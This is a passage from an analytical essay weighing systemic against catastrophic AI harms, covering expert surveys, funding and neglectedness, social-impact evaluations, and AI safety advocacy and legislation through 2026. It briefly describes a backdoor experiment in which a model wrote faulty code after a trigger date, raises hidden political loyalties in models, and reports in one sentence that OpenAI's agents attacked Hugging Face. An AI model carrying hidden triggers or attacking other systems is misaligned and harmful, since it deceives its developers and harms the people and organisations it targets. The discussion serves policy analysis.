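Power centralisation is clearly systemic, and the experts rated it almost exactly as severe as weapons. The differences in severity among these five risks are too small to mean much. Environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment" ranked outside the top five, but the experts still gave them a 12% and 11% chance, respectively, of catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took practical steps, compared with 9% for misaligned AI.

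These numbers depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that systemic harms deserve as much attention as misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues included anything that caused more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. That sum is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output, and a wave of unemployment could easily exceed it without threatening humanity's future. They put a permanent authoritarian regime, which would be far worse, at the same level. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

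Different experts also rated different risks. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 125 for misaligned AI, and people may overestimate the dangers they choose to study. The 12% and 9% could therefore reflect who answered as much as the size of the risks.

A separate question avoids this problem, because every expert could choose from the whole list. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to pick the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, the leading answers were:

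- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%);
- power centralisation (23.5%);
- disinformation and influence (22.1%);
- loss of consensus reality, where people no longer agree on basic facts (21.6%);
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and even the most popular answer got only about twice that. Power centralisation and loss of consensus reality are systemic. Disinformation campaigns are deliberate misuse, though they can damage elections and news media in much the same way. The answers show that many specialists in AI risk take systemic harms as seriously as weapons, but not that they consider those harms existential, since the question was only about harm over five years.

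The study is also weak evidence about which risks governments could reduce. One expert described power centralisation as perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk". This is plausible because companies that gain power from AI can use that power to protect their position. But practical steps cut its estimated chance of catastrophe by about 39%, nearly as much as the 43% for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues didn't say what the steps would be, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

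### Should AI safety cover every harm from AI?

If some systemic harms could contribute to catastrophe, the field might do better to stop separating the two kinds of risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that the field should define AI safety broadly, as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They think a good definition should explain what existing safety research has in common and help people reduce harm.

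On the first point, they argue that most technical safety work has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in its training data, so a method that finds the cause of one may help with the other. Some catastrophic risks are also larger versions of familiar social harms. For example, AI could permanently deprive people of political power by undermining democratic processes, which researchers on social harms have studied for years.

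On the second point, they argue that a field limited to catastrophic harm would automatically give low priority to useful work on present harms. Such a limit could also encourage gatekeeping. If two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that claimed a link to future catastrophe would seem to be doing safety research.

They recommend that conferences publish work on social and catastrophic harms together, that companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders consider projects that don't mention catastrophe.

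A field that covered everything might have no priorities and do less to prevent catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would still come first if it prevented the most harm, and would lose only its automatic priority. They suspect that it wouldn't come first, but offer little evidence.

Their answer assumes that people can compare very different projects well. If they could, a wider choice of projects would never make them worse off, because they could still pick the same ones as before. But a grant-maker would have to compare a study of biased hiring software, whose benefits are fairly easy to estimate, with a theory of how to control a machine that nobody has built. Reviewers might reasonably prefer the project they could check, even if the other had a small chance of preventing something far worse. Funders who set aside money for catastrophic risks don't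 have to make that comparison for every grant, and their staff can learn one difficult subject well.

The arguments about slow catastrophe don't require such a broad field. Someone could accept everything in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fund research on how to keep governments answerable to people whose work they no longer need, and still decline to fund research on hiring software. Biased hiring is unjust, but it is unlikely by itself to become permanent and worldwide. Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social and ethical risks have existential implications.

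If the safety community took these arguments seriously, it would give slow disasters as much consideration as sudden ones, but it could still concentrate on harms that might be irreversible. That would leave most work on bias and privacy to others, which is reasonable only if they have the money and influence to do it.

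## Do other communities already cover systemic harms?

Other communities cover some of AI's social harms well. Many researchers test AI models for bias, for example, and labour economists have studied automation for decades. But few people study how AI could concentrate power or make governments less dependent on their citizens. The argument for leaving systemic harms to other communities is therefore good for harms like bias but poor for harms like concentration of power, and it has become weaker as the safety community has grown richer.

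### Why leave these harms to someone else?

Defenders of a narrow focus say that it isn't neglect, because other people already study systemic harms and are better at it. Labour economists study wages, media scholars study propaganda, civil-rights groups challenge discriminatory software, and regulators can demand documents and impose fines. By contrast, very few people know how to test whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. If one of them switched to studying unemployment, they would give up rare expertise to become a novice economist.

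80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, makes a well-known version of this argument in its guide *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. The guide lists harms that AI causes now, including racist and sexist behaviour, deepfake scams, and chatbots that encouraged emotionally dependent teenagers to kill themselves. 80,000 Hours agrees that "lots of people should focus on addressing them", but it thinks work on longer-term risks needs to grow significantly, because those risks could lead to extinction or a lasting dictatorship and few people work on them.

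*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses similar reasoning to exclude spending on labour markets, fairness, privacy and disinformation from its overview. It argues that research on risks from advanced AI is "more neglected and important" in the long term.

*Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an explainer on LessWrong, gives a different reason for not concentrating on unemployment. A superintelligence that could take many people's jobs might also be able to kill everyone, and if humanity survived, machines might produce so much that nobody needed to work. This argument is about the size of the problem, so it would apply even if economists didn't study automation. It also assumes that AI able to replace most workers would soon be able to do much more. If AI could do most office jobs but couldn't overpower anyone, people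 might be out of work for many years before either extinction or abundance arrived.

### How do scale, solvability and neglectedness work?

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains that the organisation ranks problems by three factors. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Solvability, which other writers call tractability, is how much progress extra effort would bring. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd says he looks for problems that score well on all three because "that’s where an extra person can have the greatest impact".

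80,000 Hours multiplies the three factors, so it needs fairly exact definitions. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the expected percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it. Doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, but only 1% where progress is slow. The more neglected a problem is, the closer a given sum comes to doubling its resources. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to the budget of a field that has $1 billion.

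As an example with invented numbers, suppose that spending x dollars on a problem produces a benefit of w·ln(x), where w is the problem's importance and ln is the natural logarithm. The benefit of one more dollar is the derivative, w/x, which shrinks as spending grows. If catastrophic risk and systemic harm are equally important but systemic harm already gets ten times as much money, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good there. Systemic harm would have to be ten times as important as catastrophic risk for an extra dollar to do as much good.

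However, systemic harm isn't one problem. The table keeps the same totals but divides systemic harm into four areas, again with invented numbers.

| Problem | Importance (w) | Yearly spending | Benefit of an extra dollar (catastrophic risk = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 100 | $100M | 1 |
| Systemic harm as a whole | 100 | $1,000M | 0.1 |
| Jobs and wages | 45 | $600M | 0.075 |
| News and misinformation | 35 | $350M | 0.1 |
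| Competition between companies | 10 | $48M | 0.21 |
| Keeping governments answerable to people whose work they no longer need | 10 | $2M | 5 |

An extra dollar now does the most good in the area in the last row, even though that area is only a tenth as important as catastrophic risk. This did not show in the figure for systemic harm as a whole, which would be accurate for every area only if donors had divided their money in proportion to importance.

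Catastrophic risk also needs to be broken down by research area, because some areas of "AI safety" are crowded and others are nearly empty. Silva and Oduro found far more conference papers on interpretability than on auditing.

The formula overstates the value of funding empty areas. As x approaches zero, w/x grows without limit, so a donor who followed only the formula would fund whatever nobody else funded. But an area may be empty because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and a single researcher may achieve little without colleagues, data or a journal that will publish the results. Neglect is a good reason to investigate an area, but donors still have to judge whether people could do useful work there.

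80,000 Hours has applied this reasoning to a systemic harm. It ranks AI-enabled concentration of power almost level with loss of control at the top of its list. It estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, while only tens focus directly on preventing concentration of power. Its main example is a dictator or company that deliberately seizes power with AI, which is closer to misuse than to systemic harm. But it thinks the right person could do even more good by pioneering work on gradual disempowerment, which is clearly systemic.

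### Which side has more money and people?

The division-of-labour argument was strongest when the safety community was tiny. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, total AI safety spending was about $9 million in 2017. A table in the LessWrong comments on that overview gives $111.2 million for 2024, which is probably too low, since Coefficient Giving says it alone committed more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety grants for 2026 at $1 billion.

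If the formula above is right, a hundredfold increase in funding cuts the value of an extra dollar to a hundredth, unless the problem has also become more important or easier to solve. Both may well have happened. AI systems are far more capable than in 2017, and researchers can now study deception in real models. But donors who still call the field neglected need to make that case, rather than rely on the reputation it gained when its funding was $9 million.

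Foundations that care about AI's effects on society have pledged much less. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The programme averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone may spend on AI safety in 2026. If the foundations divided the money equally, each area would get $20 million a year, slightly less than Coefficient Giving is paying Epoch AI.

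The pledge may also add less than $500 million to what the foundations would have spent anyway, since part of it is grants from their own programmes. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced one such set of grants. Other money comes from a shared fund that has supported groups such as Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups.

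These are only philanthropic funds. Universities pay economists, sociologists and lawyers out of tuition fees and public research grants, and taxpayers fund regulators and statistics offices. This spending is probably much larger than Humanity AI, but it is hard to say how much of it concerns AI, because a labour economist may study chatbots one year and pensions the next. Philanthropic totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Private donors now give more to preventing catastrophe than to AI's social effects, but we can't tell from this which problem gets more resources overall.

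Staff numbers don't settle the question either. In 2022, 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem. Its newer guide cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, and suggests that a few thousand now focus on the most important risks from very capable systems. For comparison, it says the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, employs 3,000–4,000 people and the World Health Organization more than 8,000.

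That comparison shows that AI safety is a small field next to conservation or public health, but not that existential risk is more neglected than AI's effects on employment or news, because the people at those two organisations mostly work on neither. To support the division-of-labour argument, 80,000 Hours would need to count the economists, media scholars and campaigners who study AI. Conference papers don't clearly support the argument either. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025 at the ten conferences Silva and Oduro examined, but their count leaves out journals in economics, law and sociology, where much of the work on systemic harms appears.

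### Who checks the social effects of AI models?

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, tested directly whether outsiders make up for what AI developers leave undone. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them independent studies and rankings. They then scored each source from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven topics:

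- bias and stereotypes;
- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- unequal performance for different groups of people;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while independent evaluations averaged 2.64. These averages probably exaggerate the difference. Reuel and colleagues found independent studies by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias could score 3 for bias and lose nothing for ignoring carbon emissions, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. But the independent work was often the most thorough available on bias, unequal performance and sensitive content, and the division of labour seems to work fairly well for these topics.

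Outside scrutiny works badly where it depends on information that only developers have. Just 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and independent studies barely covered them either. Anyone can test a chatbot for racist answers, but those tests can't show what its moderators are paid. Outsiders also depend on developers for information about energy use. Developers evidently know how to report environmental impact, but their reporting on it fell from an average of at least 2 in mid-2022, when few of them were releasing models, to about 0.2 in the third quarter of 2025.

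Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in developing models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that their company downplayed its work on bias because of the political climate. Another said companies kept quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. These reasons are commercial and political, and have little to do with fear of extinction. Meta's reporting on bias also became vaguer over time, even though its chief scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, called worries about extinction "preposterous".

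The study covers very little of what this dispute calls systemic harm. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality, employment and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model after its release. A developer could score 3 on every topic even if its customers stopped hiring school-leavers. The study also leaves out joint evaluations by developers and groups such as METR and Britain's AI institute, since these mostly test for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Some evaluators test what a model says about women or minorities and others test whether it could help a terrorist, but neither kind of test measures effects on the labour market.

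### Does studying a harm solve it?

A harm can get worse even when many researchers study it. Independent researchers have tested models for bias in great detail, while developers have told the public less about it. Another study of biased answers may change little if no one can make companies act on earlier studies. Funding and staff numbers don't show this because they only measure effort, and a civil-rights group with excellent evidence may still have no power over the company it criticises.

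This affects what kind of help would be useful, but it isn't automatically a reason for the safety community to join in. A problem may remain unsolved because it is very hard, in which case extra money might do little good. Reuel and colleagues recommend laws that make developers disclose more, legal protection for those who report problems in good faith, and better access for independent researchers. Safety advocates also want company disclosures, and adding energy use and moderators' working conditions to a disclosure bill they already support might take far fewer resources than starting a research programme on either.

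### Which harms fall between the communities?

Harms that build up over ten or fifteen years can be too slow for the safety community and too distant for groups that deal with present abuses. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, says in its *Position Paper* that it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on human-level AI. It works on challenges in the present or near future. It is reasonable for a group with limited staff to choose this focus, and for an alignment researcher to study sudden takeovers. But if both make these choices, neither studies a slow loss of political influence.

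Institutions' dependence on AI is one example. Imagine a ministry that lets an AI system decide most claims for disability benefits. Over ten years, the officials who knew how to decide them retire. If the system then proves unreliable, or its supplier triples the price, the ministry can't easily return to having people decide claims. A scholar of public administration could have predicted the loss of skills, a safety researcher could have explained why the model fails on unusual cases, and a competition lawyer could have spotted the dependence on one supplier. Each might do good work without seeing how the three problems make one another worse.

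Shared weaknesses in software could cause a similar problem. If thousands of companies use the same model to write and check their code, one flaw might give criminals a way into all of them. Safety evaluators mainly ask whether a model can carry out an attack, and security firms mainly protect their own clients, so neither has a strong reason to count how many companies share the flaw. Financial regulators may cover part of this gap, since they already worry about banks relying on the same few technology suppliers.

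Concentration of power is poorly understood even by people who consider it a priority. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, lists basic open questions, including the relative importance of deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments and companies made rich by AI would have less reason to invest in their people. Without answers, a funder can't tell whether to pay for technical safeguards against a coup or for research on taxation.

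These examples do not prove neglect. People working on these problems may call their subject security, public administration or competition policy, so a search for "AI safety" would miss them. A funder could find many of them fairly easily by asking specialists in each field who else works on the question.

### Would the safety community's skills and access help?

Safety researchers would be most useful where a systemic harm depends on what happens inside a model. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's training data so that it wrote secure code until a certain date and faulty code afterwards, and suggests that a similar technique could make an AI secretly switch political loyalties. If governments relied on AI for policing and defence, a hidden loyalty could help a small group take power. Political scientists who study coups know which institutions plotters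 try to control, but most couldn't find a hidden instruction in a neural network, a problem safety researchers already work on.

80,000 Hours adds that ordinary alignment research would probably also help stop models from discriminating against minorities or exploiting vulnerable users. This argument is convincing when the harm comes from a faulty model, but not when employers use a reliable one to replace junior staff. Experts on deceptive AI have no special insight into what those employers or the staff they replace will do next.

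The AI safety community's access to AI companies is of limited use for studying systemic harms. Safety evaluators can sometimes test a model before release, but such tests don't reveal where the company's data labellers live or which jobs its customers are automating. Developers may not have all this information either. One person told Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing power won't give the zip code of a data centre, which makes its environmental effects hard to estimate. Friends inside a company might help a researcher get some of the information. But chatbot usage records contain private conversations and commercial secrets, and an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to ask about its moderators' pay.

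The division-of-labour argument is therefore strongest for experienced technical researchers, whose skills are hard to replace and would be wasted on most labour-market questions. It is weaker for students, who could still learn economics or public administration. It is weakest for funders, who can pay a labour economist without asking any alignment researcher to change jobs. Funders would need staff who can judge the work, but one that expects to spend $1 billion a year on AI safety can afford to hire them. Two per cent of that budget would be $20 million, as much as Humanity AI would have for labour and the economy each year if it divided its money equally.

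## How has the safety community tried to influence governments and the public?

The AI safety community has not neglected policy, but until about 2023 its approach was narrow, relying mostly on insider advocacy (influencing policy through direct access to officials, companies and experts). Since then its members have also lobbied openly for bills, campaigned in public and spent money on elections. Alongside larger groups, they have helped pass laws that make AI companies disclose more about dangerous models, and helped defeat a ban on state AI regulation. They have not persuaded the federal government to limit how fast companies improve AI.

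### Why did the community work through insiders?

Many early safety advocates feared that publicity would start a race, because ministers and investors who heard that a superintelligence would give its owner enormous power might try to build one first. This fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's book on the subject helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. According to Transformer, advocates therefore tried to prevent a disaster as quietly as possible.

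They also distrusted simple messages. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, told Transformer that he was wary of campaigning on existential risk because he wasn't confident that non-experts had enough background knowledge to contribute. He admitted he had no solution.

A public campaign also seemed unnecessary to people who already knew the executives and officials they wanted to persuade. American tax law discouraged campaigning too. Charities may spend only a limited part of their money on lobbying and none on supporting candidates, so research and fellowships were safer to fund.

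Working quietly made outsiders suspicious. Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, was one of the experts McLean interviewed by early 2024. He said the field had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals, and that outsiders found it hard to trust its motives when its actions so often led to the same results as seeking power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the leading AI companies to three big oil companies founded by people who were very worried about climate change.

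### What did access to officials achieve?

In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows might steer Congress towards distant dangers and towards licensing rules that would suit the largest companies. The arrangement was not unusual. In December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund congressional fellows through a scientific association. Fellows in Congress had a chance to influence bills, but their funding does not show whether they changed any.

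The government AI safety institutes are better evidence of influence, because people from the community helped run them. In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, chaired by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and in 2024 chose Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety. Both institutes reached agreements with leading companies to test new models.

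Safety advocates probably influenced which dangers the institutes tested for, but nobody can show that the institutes would not exist without the safety community. Before the Bletchley summit, ChatGPT had already alarmed many officials, and Britain's prime minister had discussed the risks with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Advocates got these institutes quickly because governments could create them without new laws, but that also made the institutes easy to change. Britain dropped bias as a topic for its institute in 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither institute gained the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

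### What happened when advocates backed legislation?

Only legislators could give governments such powers, and advocates needed more allies to pass a bill than to hold a private meeting. The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

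The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill together with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Some academics feared the bill would make developers stop releasing open models, because they might be liable for what other people did with them.

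The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This resembles the complaint that safety advocates think too much about models and too little about how people use them. But the industry had put heavy pressure on Newsom, so his stated reason may not have been decisive.

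Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It omits the broad duty of care that companies had opposed in SB 1047. The veto therefore delayed and weakened regulation, but the debate over SB 1047 gave Wiener a good idea of which provisions could become law.

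The second episode began in May 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. Technology companies and investors argued that fifty sets of rules would slow down American developers. Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the ban, as did many larger groups. Child-safety campaigners wanted to keep state laws on chatbots, unions wanted states to be able to protect workers, and civil-rights groups wanted rules against discriminatory software. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors also objected.

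Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose voters include many musicians, negotiated a weaker version of the ban with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Fewer senators disliked the ban than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Safety advocates were a small part of this alliance, and the ban might well have failed without them. Republican governors and child-safety groups could pressure Republican senators in a way that alignment researchers could not.

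The win was also temporary. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 a central dispute between AI-related political committees was still whether Congress should override those laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

That same month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, whose lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, while more than 150 parents, organised by ParentsTogether Action and another campaign group, urged Hochul to sign it unchanged. Instead she negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a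 first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and legislators dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The alliance with parents brought the RAISE Act more support but didn't save its strongest provisions. The act is about disasters and barely covers how chatbots treat children, but parents who already distrusted AI companies were willing to support it. In both states, the industry failed to stop transparency rules but blocked the rules that would have burdened it most.

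### Why did some advocates turn to the public?

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed its strategy most sharply. In January 2024 it announced that it would put communication and policy ahead of its own technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its leaders wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and thought this would require wide public understanding of the danger. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares toured to promote it.

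ControlAI, a British nonprofit, combined public campaigning with direct lobbying. Its staff briefed members of Parliament and the House of Lords individually and asked them to support a public statement, while its website helped voters write to their representatives. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Most had little connection to the safety community, so the campaign reached new people. However, signing a statement commits a politician to very little. The government had promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but it still hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

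In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. This was a much stronger demand than the institute's earlier call for a pause. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

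Leaders of AI companies have been much more willing to endorse a warning than a ban. None had signed the call for a ban by the end of that month, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an explainer for newcomers. Only Elon Musk had signed the 2023 call for a pause, whereas all the major company leaders signed the statement on extinction, which proposed no restrictions.

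Protests have stayed small. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. In March 2026 he organised Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco at which Soares spoke. Transformer estimated that it drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The protesters asked chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did the same. Several said something similar six months later, but they had many other reasons to, and there is no evidence that such a small protest changed their minds.

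Public campaigning also brought risks that insiders had worried about. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group, over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. The arrest made it easy for opponents to portray the campaigners as dangerous, though one alleged attacker is poor evidence that public warnings lead to violence.

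The turn to the public also gave the community new access to politicians. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. By September he was calling for an immediate pause in AI development, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes him making this case at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington where Bannon also spoke. MIRI had wanted a ban and a treaty for years, so the meeting may have made Sanders's demands more specific. But he had already discussed the danger publicly with Geoffrey Hinton in November 2025, and he may have asked for the meeting because he already agreed.

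### What did the warnings of 2026 change?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

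The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, and the blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to change the pace now. Fortune (2026) suggested that the careful wording might reflect the regulatory climate. Export controls had just forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and officials' concerns had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. So the government was already willing to hold back individual products, though it had no policy of slowing the industry.

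Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies in a post of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

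Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. This makes it unlikely that he was trying to raise the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He was predicting what competition would do to the company, which is weaker evidence than a report of misconduct.

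Days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
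2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

A company can take the first step alone. The second is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had also reported in July that no company wanted to slow down by itself.

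Texas Public Radio credits Coxon with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Coxon may have affected the timing, but Amodei gave two other reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei had also signed the employees' letter six weeks before Coxon resigned.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal, and Altman said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, which is understandable, since Amodei also wanted tighter limits on selling China advanced chips. The safety community's ties to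 effective altruism had made it easy to attack, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

### What is in the White House accord, and who stayed out?

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent committee of its board responsibility for the whole arrangement.

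The accord is voluntary, with no penalties or timetable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch but did not sign. Every signatory apart from Trump represented a technology company, so the unions, parents' groups and civil-rights groups that had helped defeat the ban on state laws had no part in the agreement. The controls are meant to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and systems that act against their developers' intentions, but they do not cover job losses or discrimination.

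*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea for the accord came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. The accord could still be seen as a success for insider advocacy, since safety researchers had long wanted outside checks on AI companies and Amodei had asked for them two weeks before it. But it omits what Amodei wanted most, a limit on the pace of progress. Executives who opposed tougher rules may have accepted outside auditors partly to avoid those rules.

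Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories left open turning the measures into law. In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presented them as a minimum and opposed any broad override of state laws.

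### What did political spending achieve?

By then both sides had spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wanted light federal regulation, had donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Public First network supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

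Leading the Future and committees that favoured AI safety fought hardest over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while the committees that favoured AI safety spent over $19 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher by about 39% to 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

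The effect of each side's money is unclear. Lasher was the favourite from the start, with endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. When Leading the Future entered the race, Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market was 10% and Lasher's was 61%. On the eve of the vote, their chances were 31% and 68%. Much of Bores's rise came as other candidates' chances fell, but he also gained on Lasher, perhaps because the attacks brought him national press coverage and new donors.

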